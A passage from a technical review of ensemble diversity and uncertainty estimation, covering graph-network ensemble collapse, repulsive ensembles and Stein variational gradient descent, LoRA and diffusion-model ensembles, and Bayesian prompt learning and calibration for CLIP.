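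Vieira and colleagues illustrated the effect by training networks on a path of 100 nodes. Members that did not use the graph disagreed freely between the training nodes. GCN members deviated from one another more smoothly, and deeper GCNs barely disagreed.

### What the bound leaves unexplained

The bound explains collapse only if message passing keeps ρ small. Vieira and colleagues rely on Cai and Wang's earlier result that the energy of a GCN's internal features shrinks with each layer if the weights are small enough, but training does not guarantee this. The result also uses a different version of the energy, which scales each node's value according to its number of neighbours. The theorem can use either version, but Bison and Sperduti (2025) point out in *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* that the two behave differently, and that the scaled energy can approach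 zero while connected nodes keep different values.

Chameleon, the heterophilous dataset, had the largest likelihood gain and the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty among the regression tasks. The bound is compatible with this, since predictions that must change between neighbours may need a larger ρ, which would loosen the bound. But a looser bound only allows the members to disagree, and they would still agree if they all learned the same abrupt changes. The theorem also does not cover MolHIV and QM9, where the networks make one prediction per molecule, although the ensembles gained little there too.

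Smoothness alone cannot explain the failure on PEMS either. The Gaussian process also assumes that speeds vary smoothly along the roads, yet its uncertainty is substantial far from the sensors. The Bayesian GCN passes messages in much the same way as the ensemble's members but had a far better NLL, even though it samples its weights from around a single solution, which usually produces less diverse predictions than separate training.

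The bound cannot explain this difference because it ignores training dynamics and only limits how much a method's predictions can vary. Vieira and colleagues suggest that separate training runs find different weights for nearly the same function, while the Bayesian network is designed to spread its predictions around one solution. The comparison does not test this idea cleanly, because the Bayesian GCN had hidden layers half as wide as the ensemble's (50 units instead of 100), and narrower networks tend to disagree more.

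## Repulsion between ensemble members

The graph networks in the previous section learned similar functions although each trained separately, and nothing in their training worked against this. Each member of a deep ensemble takes steps of the form

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε ∇ln p(θᵢ | D)

where θᵢ is the member's weights and ε is the step size. The step does not depend on the other members, so two members heading for the same solution will both reach it. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, D'Angelo and Fortuin point out that the members can end up in different solutions only through their random starting weights, the noise from mini-batches and the number of separate solutions that exist. They also suggest why the starting weights matter less in larger networks. Training gets stuck in a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction at once, which becomes less likely as units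 are added.

Repulsion changes this by adding a term to each member's step that depends on where the other members are.

### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced the method (SVGD) from which most later versions of repulsion descend. It moves M sets of weights, called particles, at the same time. In an ensemble, each particle is one member. Every step is

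θᵢ ← θᵢ + (ε/M) Σⱼ [κ(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇ln p(θⱼ | D) + ∇κ(θⱼ, θᵢ)]

where the sum includes particle i itself and both gradients are with respect to θⱼ. The usual choice of kernel κ is

κ(θⱼ, θᵢ) = exp(−‖θⱼ − θᵢ‖² / h)

where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the kernel falls as the particles move apart.

The term with ∇ln p attracts each particle to regions of high posterior density. It averages the gradients of all the particles, giving more weight to nearby ones. The repulsion term, ∇κ, equals (2/h)(θᵢ − θⱼ)κ(θⱼ, θᵢ) for this kernel and pushes particle i directly away from particle j.

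Liu and Wang derived both terms by finding the movement that most quickly reduces the KL divergence from the particles' distribution to the posterior. That divergence falls when the particles move to more probable weights and when they spread out.

With a single particle, SVGD has no repulsion and reduces to ordinary training. Every particle also trains this way as h approaches zero, because the particles then no longer affect one another. Practitioners usually set h = med²/ln M, where med is the median distance between particles.

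### Why a few particles still collapse

SVGD converges to the posterior as the number of particles grows without limit. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, tested it with 50 to 200 particles on a Gaussian with variance 1 in every dimension. The particles had the right mean but too little variance, and the shortfall grew with the number of dimensions.

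The repulsion is too weak in high dimensions for any bandwidth h. If two particles are a distance d apart and differ by δ in one weight, the repulsion on that weight is (2δ/h)exp(−d²/h), which is largest when h = d² and then equals about 0.74δ/d². If the particles differ by about 1 in each of D weights, d² is about D, so the repulsion on each weight is at most about 0.74/D. The pull towards the mode does not shrink like this as D grows. For particles with a Gaussian distribution, Zhuo and colleagues proved an upper bound on the repulsion that falls roughly as 1/√D.

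With five equidistant particles, the usual bandwidth rule and a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 in every dimension, attraction and repulsion balance when the particles are about 2.0 apart, regardless of the number of dimensions D. Independent samples from the same posterior are typically √(2D) apart, so the particles are much too close together when D is large.

| Dimensions | Distance between independent samples | Distance between five SVGD particles |
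|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 2.0 |

A neural network's posterior has many modes, so particles that start far apart may still end up in different ones. Their separation is then due mostly to the random starts rather than to repulsion.

Some remedies measure distance in fewer dimensions at a time. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) computes the repulsion on one-dimensional projections and recovered the correct variance of a Gaussian. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) attributes the underestimated variance to the choice of kernel. On a 20-dimensional Gaussian, the variance was 0.35 with the usual kernel and close to the correct value of 1 with a linear one. But a linear kernel suits a Gaussian, so this result does not establish which kernel to use for a neural network.

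### Repulsive deep ensembles

D'Angelo and Fortuin started from the deep ensemble and asked what its members would need in order to sample from the posterior. Suppose that there are very many members, with density ρ, and that each one moves according to

dθ/dt = ∇ln p(θ | D) − ∇ln ρ(θ)

The second term drives members away from crowded regions. The two terms cancel everywhere only when ρ equals the posterior, so that is where the movement stops. A handful of members has no smooth density, so the method estimates one by centring a kernel on each member. This gives the update

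θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε [∇ln p(θᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇κ(θᵢ, θⱼ) / Σⱼ κ(θᵢ, θⱼ)]

with the kernel's gradient now taken with respect to θᵢ. Each member follows its own loss gradient, as in a deep ensemble, whereas SVGD averages gradients across members that may be in different modes.

The ensemble is Bayesian in the sense that it converges to the posterior as the number of members goes to infinity. This guarantee implies little about an ensemble of five. In the calculation above, five members that repel each other through the distance between their weights settle even closer together, about 1.3 apart.

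Repulsion in weight space has another weakness. Because of permutation symmetry, members can satisfy the repulsion by becoming copies of one another with their hidden units in a different order. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion in function space, where the kernel compares the members' outputs:

1. Run every member on the same batch of training inputs.
2. For each member, find the change in its outputs that would fit the labels better and move them away from the other members' outputs.
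3. Convert that change into a change of weights, using the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

On a one-dimensional regression problem, plain deep ensembles and weight-space repulsion both underestimated the uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data. Function-space repulsion came close to the result of a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run.

The results on images were less consistent. The table compares a deep ensemble with the kernel-density version of each kind of repulsion. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for the Fashion-MNIST (clothing) classifiers and house numbers for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The AUROC columns use either the entropy of the averaged prediction or the members' disagreement.

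| Data and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, deep ensemble | 91.1% | 0.012 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| Clothing, weight space | 91.2% | 0.014 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| Clothing, function space | 91.3% | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 85.6% | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10, weight space | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| CIFAR-10, function space | 84.9% | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

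On CIFAR-10, function-space repulsion made disagreement slightly better at detecting house numbers but made entropy clearly worse. The entropy of the plain deep ensemble was the best detector. Weight-space repulsion changed little on either dataset, as expected if it is weak in high dimensions.

These 2021 results come from small classifiers, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about current systems. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), physicists have since used repulsive ensembles to approximate particle-collision amplitudes, calibrate detector energies and estimate cosmological parameters.

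### Separate kernels for attraction and repulsion

In SVGD, the kernel also determines how much each member's update draws on the other members' gradients, and a function-space kernel can do this poorly. Two networks with similar outputs may have very different weights, so a gradient that improves one may be useless to the other. In *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles*, D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel (2021) tried a hybrid that uses a weight-space kernel to average gradients and a function-space kernel to repel members. The hybrid is not guaranteed to reach the posterior.

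On clothing images, the best hybrid had an accuracy of 89.1% and an entropy AUROC of 0.959, compared with 88.9% and 0.938 for a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was the most accurate method, at 85.4%, and the best hybrid raised AUROC only from 0.854 to 0.861. An earlier function-space version of SVGD did much worse on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 81.9% and an AUROC of 0.782. It passes every gradient through the derivatives of the member being updated, even gradients that came from other members.

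Adding random noise to the steps made a larger difference. The same hybrid then reached 86.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.890 on CIFAR-10, but its ECE rose from 0.069 to 0.220. A Langevin sampler, which has the noise but no repulsion, had an AUROC of 0.861 and an ECE of 0.065. The repulsion therefore improved the detection of house numbers but made calibration much worse.

### Repulsion on training inputs

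Function-space repulsion acts directly only at the inputs where the kernel compares the members. These are usually training inputs, where the members should agree. Suppose the training data are y = 0 at x = −1 and x = 1. The functions x² − 1 and 1 − x² both fit perfectly, but at x = 3 they predict 8 and −8. A kernel that compares outputs only at the training inputs has the same value for this pair as for two copies of x² − 1, so the repulsion does not favor the pair that disagrees at x = 3. If the members do not fit the labels exactly, the repulsion pushes their predictions apart at −1 and 1, and it can affect their predictions at x = 3 only indirectly.

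One alternative is to choose the repulsion inputs separately. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes an ensemble of output layers that share one network and are penalized for making similar predictions on a chosen set of "repulsion samples". These can include inputs unlike the training data, but the user has to guess which kinds of unfamiliar input will matter.

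Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, also put several output layers, or heads, on one frozen network. They compared a penalty that makes the heads' weights orthogonal with one that reduces correlations between the heads' activations. The table shows ensembles of ten on a small network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC is computed from mutual information, except for the single network, where it is computed from confidence.

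| Method | Variance of predictions (× 10⁻³) | ECE | AUROC, the other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with orthogonal weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with decorrelated activations | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

Decorrelating the activations raised the variance of the predictions about 170-fold and improved calibration, but it made both kinds of unfamiliar image harder to detect. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues attribute the poorer detection to the small network's weak features. If the shared features do not distinguish a house number from a car, one of the familiar classes, the ensemble members disagree more about both.

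With a stronger 18-layer residual network and 32 heads, decorrelation did help. Compared with orthogonal weights, it raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and from 0.892 to 0.912 on very different ones, and it cut ECE from 0.044 to 0.008. With a penalty eight times as strong, diversity kept rising, but AUROC fell to 0.765 and 0.833 and ECE rose to 0.206. Even at the best setting, the heads detected unfamiliar images only about as well as the single network's confidence, which had AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.909.

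### Repulsion between fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves far fewer weights to push apart. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes Bella, a 2025 method that applies SVGD to several LoRA adapters on one frozen model. Each adapter needs its own forward and backward pass during training.

In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) compared repulsion with plain ensembling on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. They used ordinary LoRA and also adapters of the form USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns. Their method projects U and V after each step to keep the columns orthonormal. The table gives averages over six question-answering datasets for four-member ensembles.

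| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter | 78.9% | 0.181 | 1.40 |
| LoRA, plain ensemble | 80.1% | 0.160 | 1.12 |
| LoRA with SVGD | 80.1% | 0.130 | 1.08 |
| Orthonormal adapters, plain ensemble | 80.3% | 0.157 | 1.12 |
| Orthonormal adapters with repulsion | 80.6% | 0.113 | 0.91 |

Repulsion improved calibration with both kinds of adapter and did not reduce accuracy. It acted on the weights, although repulsion between weights seemed to achieve little in the image classifiers. One possible reason for the difference is that Tran and colleagues use the average loss per question where the posterior uses the sum, which weakens the attraction relative to the repulsion unless a scale factor compensates. The improvement could come from less confident members as well as from greater disagreement, and calibration scores cannot separate the two.

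*Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a repulsion designed to avoid conflict with the labels. For each training example, the method removes the probability of the true class from each member's prediction and rescales the remaining probabilities, which the paper calls "non-maximal" predictions, to a vector of length 1. It then favors a large determinant for the matrix of dot products between these vectors. This determinant equals the square of the volume the vectors span.

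Suppose two members both give the true class a probability of 0.8, and there are two wrong classes. If both put the other 0.2 on the same wrong class, the determinant is 0. If they put it on different wrong classes, the determinant is 1, and each wrong class gets 0.1 in the average. Neither member has to become less accurate. But the determinant would also be 1 if each member put only 0.001 on its wrong class, although the two predictions would then be almost identical.

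The other part of the method trains each member so that its loss stays low even after a small weight change that raises the loss. This favors flat regions of the loss landscape.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned four LoRA members of a vision transformer on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Average accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 70.9% for SVGD and 67.0% for a deep ensemble, and ECE was 0.14, compared with 0.18 and 0.20. These baselines look weak, because a single ordinary LoRA model did better than both, with an average accuracy of 72.0% and an ECE of 0.17. The paper's table lists that model's average accuracy as 68.4%, which doesn't match its scores on the 19 tasks. The four-member ensemble was therefore 1.6 points more accurate than the single model.

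On the same six question-answering datasets that Tran and colleagues used, the method had an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.123, compared with 77.3% and 0.193 for a plain ensemble. The repulsion may have contributed little to this improvement. The determinant is always zero when there are more members than wrong classes, and these questions have two to four possible answers, so at most three wrong ones. With four members, the repulsion term could have had an effect only if the predictions covered more than the listed answers.

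BLoB, which learns a Gaussian over the weights of one adapter, had an ECE of 0.121 and an accuracy of 78.8% in this comparison, but an ECE of 0.055 and an accuracy of 69.4% in the tests by Tran and colleagues. Such large differences between two runs of the same baseline suggest that the training settings matter at least as much as the repulsion.

### Diversity in ensembles of diffusion models

Repulsion can make members disagree by making them worse. Rewarding disagreement did this in pairs of small language models and in Abe and colleagues' large image classifiers. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that more diverse members did not help image generators either. These generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, using a neural network to estimate the direction of each step. The researchers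 trained five such networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged their estimates at every step.

They increased diversity by giving the output layer larger initial weights, or by training each network without two of the ten classes, rather than by using a kernel to push the networks apart. The table gives image quality as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

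| Training | Average FID of one network | FID of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.79 | 4.98 |
| Larger initial output weights | 5.07 | 5.21 |
| Each network misses two classes | 9.65 | 7.13 |

Larger initial weights made the networks' estimates more diverse, but both the networks and their ensemble generated worse images than with ordinary training. Omitting classes from the networks' training data gave the ensemble more errors to correct. Averaging improved on the individual networks, but the ensemble was still much worse than one ordinary network trained on every class.

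The mismatch between loss and image quality explains part of this. With ordinary training, averaging reduced the loss the networks minimize from 0.0284 to 0.0280, as the theory of ensembles predicts, but the images did not improve. With larger initial weights, the ensemble's loss was no lower than a single network's, so the added diversity did not help by that measure either. Razafindralambo and colleagues also stopped training early to get weaker networks with more varied errors. Ensembling improved the images most when the networks were weak. As the networks trained for longer, the benefit shrank, and eventually ensembling made the images worse.

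## Prompt learning and recognition of unseen classes

Pushing ensemble members apart should help most when many solutions fit the training data equally well. Prompt learning is such a case because it adapts a large pretrained image classifier using only a few labelled photographs per class. Its standard test also includes classes absent from the fine-tuning data, on which those solutions can give different answers.

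### Matching images to text

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining) is a 2021 model with one encoder for images and another for text. Its training gave images and their captions similar features. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose text features best match the image features. If s_c is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class c, then

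p(c | x) = exp(100 s_c) / Σₖ exp(100 sₖ)

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If cat and dog are the only candidates, with similarities of 0.28 and 0.26, cat gets a probability of 0.88. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.02, the probability would be 0.993. Adding a class only requires writing another sentence.

The words around the class name are the prompt, and changing them can change the accuracy. CoOp, an early prompt-learning method, replaces them with vectors that training adjusts:

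[v₁, v₂, …, v_M, class name]

CoOp puts the same M vectors before every class name and trains them to raise the probability of the correct labels, keeping both encoders frozen. The later methods MaPLe and MMRL add trained vectors to several layers of both the text and image encoders. MaPLe computes the image vectors from the text vectors, while MMRL computes both from one shared set.

### Accuracy on seen and unseen classes

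The class name is separate from the learned vectors, so a user can put a new name after them. Researchers therefore split a dataset's classes into seen and unseen groups, train the prompt on photographs of the seen classes (usually 16 per class), and test it on both groups. They summarize the two accuracies, a and b, by their harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either accuracy is low.

In each half of the test, the classifier chooses only among the class names in that half. It never has to detect that a photograph belongs to none of its training classes, so the test measures generalization rather than out-of-distribution detection.

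Across 11 datasets, untuned CLIP correctly classifies an average of 69.34% of photographs from the seen classes and 74.22% from the unseen ones. CoOp raises average accuracy on the seen classes to 82.69% but lowers it on the unseen ones to 63.22%. On a dataset of textures, it gains 26 percentage points on the seen classes and loses 19 on the unseen ones.

Training optimizes the vectors only in combination with the seen names. The text encoder processes the vectors and the name together, so a change to the vectors that improves the features for the seen names can worsen those for an unseen name. Longer training can increase this harm. When Bendou and colleagues trained MaPLe on photographs of flowers for 15 epochs instead of 5, accuracy rose from 96.33% to 97.23% on the seen classes and fell from 73.33% to 70.90% on the unseen ones.

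### Repulsion from the previous cycle

Bendou and colleagues start from the observation that many prompts have equally low training loss but generalize differently. Their method, ReBaPL, samples several prompts and averages their predictions. It can be added to an existing method such as MaPLe or MMRL:

1. Run one cycle of cyclical sampling and save the prompt at the end.
2. Begin another cycle. At each step, pass a batch of images through the network with the current prompt and with the saved one, and measure the distance d between the two sets of features.
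3. Add a push that increases d, and save the new prompt at the end of the cycle.
4. After the last cycle, average the predictions of all the saved prompts.

The main experiments use three cycles of five epochs and save one prompt from each, so the ensemble has three members.

The push comes from a potential that is high when the features are similar:

V = 1/(d² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each step moves the prompt by −ξ∇V, where ξ sets the strength of the repulsion. If d were the ordinary distance between two sets of weights, the repulsion would have magnitude 2ξd/(d² + ε)². When d² is much larger than ε, this is approximately 2ξ/d³, so doubling the distance reduces the repulsion to about one eighth.

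Each cycle is repelled only by the one before it, so the third prompt can return to the mode of the first. The repulsion also stays on while the algorithm collects samples and does not shrink with the step size, so the saved prompts are not exact samples from the original posterior.

Bendou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a posterior that has two Gaussian peaks. A Langevin sampler first settles in one of them. In the next cycle, a sampler without repulsion goes to the same peak, while one repelled by the first sample goes to the other. Very strong repulsion dominates the sampler's path.

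A one-dimensional version shows how strongly the result depends on ξ. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks at 0 and 4, each with variance 1, and the first sample is at 0. The table shows where a second sample stops if it starts just above 0 and moves without noise, with ε ignored.

| Repulsion strength ξ | Resting place |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 5.3 |

At ξ = 0.1, the two samples differ but still share a peak. At ξ = 3, the second sample reaches the other peak and stops close to its top. At ξ = 100, it overshoots to a point where the density is about 40% of the peak value. Bendou and colleagues describe a similar trade-off on a dataset of human actions, where weak repulsion improved the results less and strong repulsion caused too much exploration.

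The two-peak example uses the distance between weights, whereas ReBaPL uses the distance between features. The example therefore shows that repulsion can move a sampler to a new mode, but it doesn't show that pushing features apart does so in a real network.

### Results on eleven datasets

The table gives average accuracies from Bendou and colleagues, who reran MaPLe and MMRL. The harmonic means are recalculated from the two accuracy columns.

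| Method | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 69.34% | 74.22% | 71.70% |
| CoOp | 82.69% | 63.22% | 71.66% |
| MaPLe | 82.03% | 75.03% | 78.37% |
| MaPLe with ReBaPL | 83.28% | 76.08% | 79.52% |
| MMRL | 85.54% | 76.52% | 80.78% |
| MMRL with ReBaPL | 85.74% | 77.44% | 81.38% |

ReBaPL improved both methods on both groups of classes. The paper prints a harmonic mean of 80.59% for MMRL, which makes the improvement on MMRL look like 0.79 points instead of 0.60.

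Much of the gain for MMRL comes from EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, where unseen-class accuracy rose by 6.43 points. The average gain on the other ten datasets was 0.44 points. The rerun baseline was also fairly weak, with unseen-class accuracies of 77.20% on EuroSAT and 76.52% on average. *VaMP* (Cheng and Han, 2025) lists published accuracies for MMRL of 80.17% and 77.16%. Against the published average, ReBaPL's advantage is only 0.28 points. The gains for MaPLe are spread more widely, with improvements on seven datasets, no change on one and losses of less than a point on three.

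Bendou and colleagues also trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested on the other ten datasets without further training. Average accuracy rose from 65.63% to 66.77% for MaPLe and from 66.87% to 67.62% for MMRL. EuroSAT again accounted for more than 40% of each gain. On four altered versions of ImageNet, including one made up of sketches, all the gains were below one point.

### How much the repulsion adds

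Unlike MaPLe, ReBaPL averages several sampled prompts and pushes them apart. An experiment without the repulsion separates its effect from that of averaging. The researchers tried two feature distances, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance.

| Version | Seen classes | Unseen classes | Harmonic mean, printed | Harmonic mean, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaPLe | 82.03% | 75.03% | 78.37% | 78.37% |
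| Sampling without repulsion | 83.39% | 75.47% | 78.93% | 79.23% |
| Repulsion, Wasserstein | 83.39% | 75.86% | 79.44% | 79.45% |
| Repulsion, MMD | 83.28% | 76.08% | 79.52% | 79.52% |

Sampling alone produces the whole gain on the seen classes and a 0.44-point gain on the unseen ones. Repulsion adds another 0.39 to 0.61 points on the unseen classes. The printed harmonic mean for sampling without repulsion does not match the reported accuracies. When the mean is recalculated from those accuracies, repulsion improves it by 0.2 to 0.3 points instead of 0.5 to 0.6.

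An improvement this small could partly be chance. In *M-PFT*, Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) found that MMRL's accuracy on unseen classes had an average standard deviation of about 0.5 points across random seeds. If every dataset in the ReBaPL comparison varied by that much, the average difference between two methods over 11 datasets and three seeds would have a standard error of about 0.13 points. The effect of repulsion would then be larger than expected from chance, but a single highly variable dataset could make the true standard error much larger. The ReBaPL researchers also reported results for the better of the two distances for each base method, which slightly favors ReBaPL.

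The most important missing comparison is with an ensemble of independently trained prompts. Training three MaPLe prompts for five epochs each would take the same 15 epochs as ReBaPL's three cycles, and Bendou and colleagues already trained MaPLe with three seeds to average its accuracy. The 15-epoch test on flowers shows that training one prompt for longer does not explain the gain, but it does not show whether three separate prompts would do as well as three repelled ones.

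The number of cycles matters more than the number of samples taken from each. On textures, one sampled prompt had a harmonic mean of about 67.5%, hardly better than MaPLe, while three cycles reached about 70.5% and ten about 72%. On flowers, taking five samples from each cycle instead of one raised unseen-class accuracy only from 73.93% to 74.23%. One would expect this pattern if samples within a cycle stay in one mode and different cycles reach different modes, although the two tests used different datasets.

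Direct evidence of diversity is limited to three saved prompts on EuroSAT, the dataset with MMRL's largest gain. On 100 test images, the average Wasserstein distance between the prompts' features was greater with repulsion than without it. Repulsion is designed to increase a feature distance, so this result confirms that it works as intended. It is little evidence that the predictions differ, because two prompts can have different features and still choose the same labels. Bendou and colleagues do not report measurements of label disagreement, mutual information, calibration or OOD detection, so their experiments do not show whether the ensemble's uncertainty improved.

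### Other distributions over prompts

In *Make Prompts Adaptable*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2024) used Stein particles to train four prompts that repel one another. Their method, APP, also has a prior centred on a prompt that a small network predicts from the training images. At test time, APP mixes the learned text features with features predicted from the test image, so each classifier depends partly on that image.

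APP averaged 83.0% accuracy on seen classes and 65.8% on unseen ones, compared with 82.4% and 63.6% for ProDA, an earlier method that fits a Gaussian to the text features of several prompts. Bendou and colleagues list APP's results beside those of MaPLe and MMRL, but Cho and colleagues tested APP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, while the other methods used a vision transformer. The choice of encoder has a large effect on accuracy. CoCoOp, a version of CoOp that adapts the prompt to each image, scored 53.6% on unseen classes with ResNet-50 and 71.69% with the transformer. APP's low figure is therefore not evidence that Stein particles work worse than cyclical sampling.

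Cho and colleagues also compared Stein updates, which push prompts apart, with ordinary gradient descent on four prompts. This is the closest result here to the comparison missing for ReBaPL. They used one, two or four training images per class and measured accuracy without holding out any classes. Stein updates changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points on everyday objects and food. On EuroSAT they raised it by 0.1 to 2.5 points, but the standard deviations were 2 to 5 points, so the effect of repulsion there is uncertain.

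As evidence of diversity, the researchers clustered the test images by their features and counted how many of the prompts' text features fell in each cluster. APP's text features were spread more evenly than ProDA's, which suggests that its prompts together cover more kinds of image. However, this doesn't measure how often the prompts disagree about the same image.

Cheng and Han's method, VaMP, fits a separate Gaussian over text prompts for each image. Small networks predict the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation from the image features, and VaMP averages the predictions from ten prompts drawn from it. During training, the prior depends on the average features of the image's class. All ten draws for an image come from a single-peaked distribution whose peak moves from image to image.

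With MMRL as its base, VaMP averaged 86.45% accuracy on seen classes and 78.67% on unseen ones. Its unseen-class average was the highest of the methods compared.

| Version | Unseen classes, MaPLe as base | Unseen classes, MMRL as base |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all images | 75.14% | 77.16% |
| A prompt for each image | 76.95% | 78.13% |
| Sampled prompts for each image | 77.32% | 78.45% |
| Prior that depends on the class | 78.07% | 78.67% |

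Sampling added only 0.37 and 0.32 points, much less than adapting the prompt to each image. The overall score is therefore weak evidence that a posterior helps, whether it has one peak or several. Bendou and colleagues could not test VaMP because its code was unavailable, and the two papers' baselines differ too much for a direct ranking of their methods.

A Bayesian method can also improve generalization without an ensemble of different prompts. *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Ko and Park, 2025) places a prior on the classifier's raw scores, with a mean taken from the pretrained model. The prior favors predictions close to those of untuned CLIP, which already handles unseen classes well.

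### Confidence on unseen classes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* that prompt learning tends to make CLIP underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on unseen ones. They had expected the opposite, since the model has trained on the seen classes and should be less confident about the others. On unseen textures, when CoOp's confidence was just below 0.9, its accuracy was 42 percentage points lower. The gap was 19 points for MaPLe and 1 point for ProGrad, which allows only training updates compatible with untuned CLIP.

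*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) traces both errors to the gap between the two highest class scores. Prompt learning makes this gap too small on seen classes and too large on unseen ones.

Temperature scaling either raises or lowers confidence for all classes, so it cannot correct overconfidence on some classes and underconfidence on others at the same time. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with CoOp.

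| Correction | ECE, seen classes | ECE, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 13.84% |
| Temperature fitted to seen classes | 2.57% | 12.95% |
| Temperature fitted to unseen classes | 13.05% | 7.56% |
| Distance-aware correction | 2.95% | 7.00% |

The paper's own method, distance-aware correction, needs only the class names. It measures how close an unseen class's text features are to those of the nearest seen classes, and divides this closeness by its value in untuned CLIP. When the model predicts that class, the method multiplies the factor of 100 in CLIP's formula by this ratio. If tuning has reduced the closeness to 0.6 of its original value, the factor becomes 60. With two candidate classes, a similarity gap of 0.03 then gives a confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.95.

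Moving the text features even slightly can change confidence a lot. Let z be a class's text features before tuning, φ its features afterwards, and θ the angle between them. All features have length 1, so the distance between z and φ is 2 sin(θ/2). For an image with features v,

|100 v·φ − 100 v·z| ≤ 200 sin(θ/2)

Ahamed and colleagues use this bound to explain overconfidence on unseen classes. Turning the features by 1 degree can change a class's score by up to 1.7, and turning them by 5 degrees can change it by up to 8.7. With two classes, a score difference of 3 is enough for a confidence of 0.95. A small turn could therefore produce high confidence, although the bound doesn't determine whether a score rises or falls.

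The next table compares ECE on unseen classes in two studies. Wang and colleagues averaged over 11 datasets, and Ahamed and colleagues over 10. KgCoOp trains one prompt while keeping its text features close to those of handwritten prompts.

| Method | Wang and colleagues | Ahamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | – | 4.65% |
| CoOp | 13.84% | 12.63% |
| ProDA | 4.27% | 9.03% |
| MaPLe | 5.77% | 6.18% |
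| KgCoOp | 4.36% | 3.90% |
| ProGrad | 4.22% | 4.52% |
| MMRL | – | 3.72% |

ProDA is the only method in the table that learns a distribution over prompts. It was better calibrated than CoOp in both studies, but its ECE was more than twice as high in one as in the other. KgCoOp and ProGrad were about as well calibrated as ProDA in the first study and much better calibrated in the second, although each learns a single prompt. Staying close to the pretrained model therefore seems to matter more for calibration on unseen classes than having several prompts.

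Other experiments support this explanation. Sharifdeen and colleagues added two terms to the training loss, one that stabilizes the gaps between class scores and another that keeps the mean and covariance of the text features close to those of untuned CLIP. On unseen classes, these terms reduced ECE from 12.45% to 4.79% for CoOp and from 5.76% to 4.23% for MaPLe, with almost no loss of accuracy.

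These results suggest that ReBaPL might improve MaPLe's calibration on unseen classes, where MaPLe is overconfident, because averaging prompts that disagree lowers confidence. On seen classes, averaging could worsen the existing underconfidence. MMRL has less room to improve, since its ECE on unseen classes is already below that of untuned CLIP.

The effect also depends on where the repulsion moves the features. Ahamed and colleagues tested a different repulsion term in MaPLe that pushes the text features of different classes apart within one prompt. Used alone, the term raised ECE on unseen classes from 6.18% to 6.80% and lowered accuracy from 75.64% to 72.06%. When they also penalized the angle between each class's tuned and untuned features, ECE fell to 4.08% and accuracy rose to 76.10%. ReBaPL pushes whole prompts apart instead of classes, but it could have a similar problem if this moves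 the features away from the pretrained model's.
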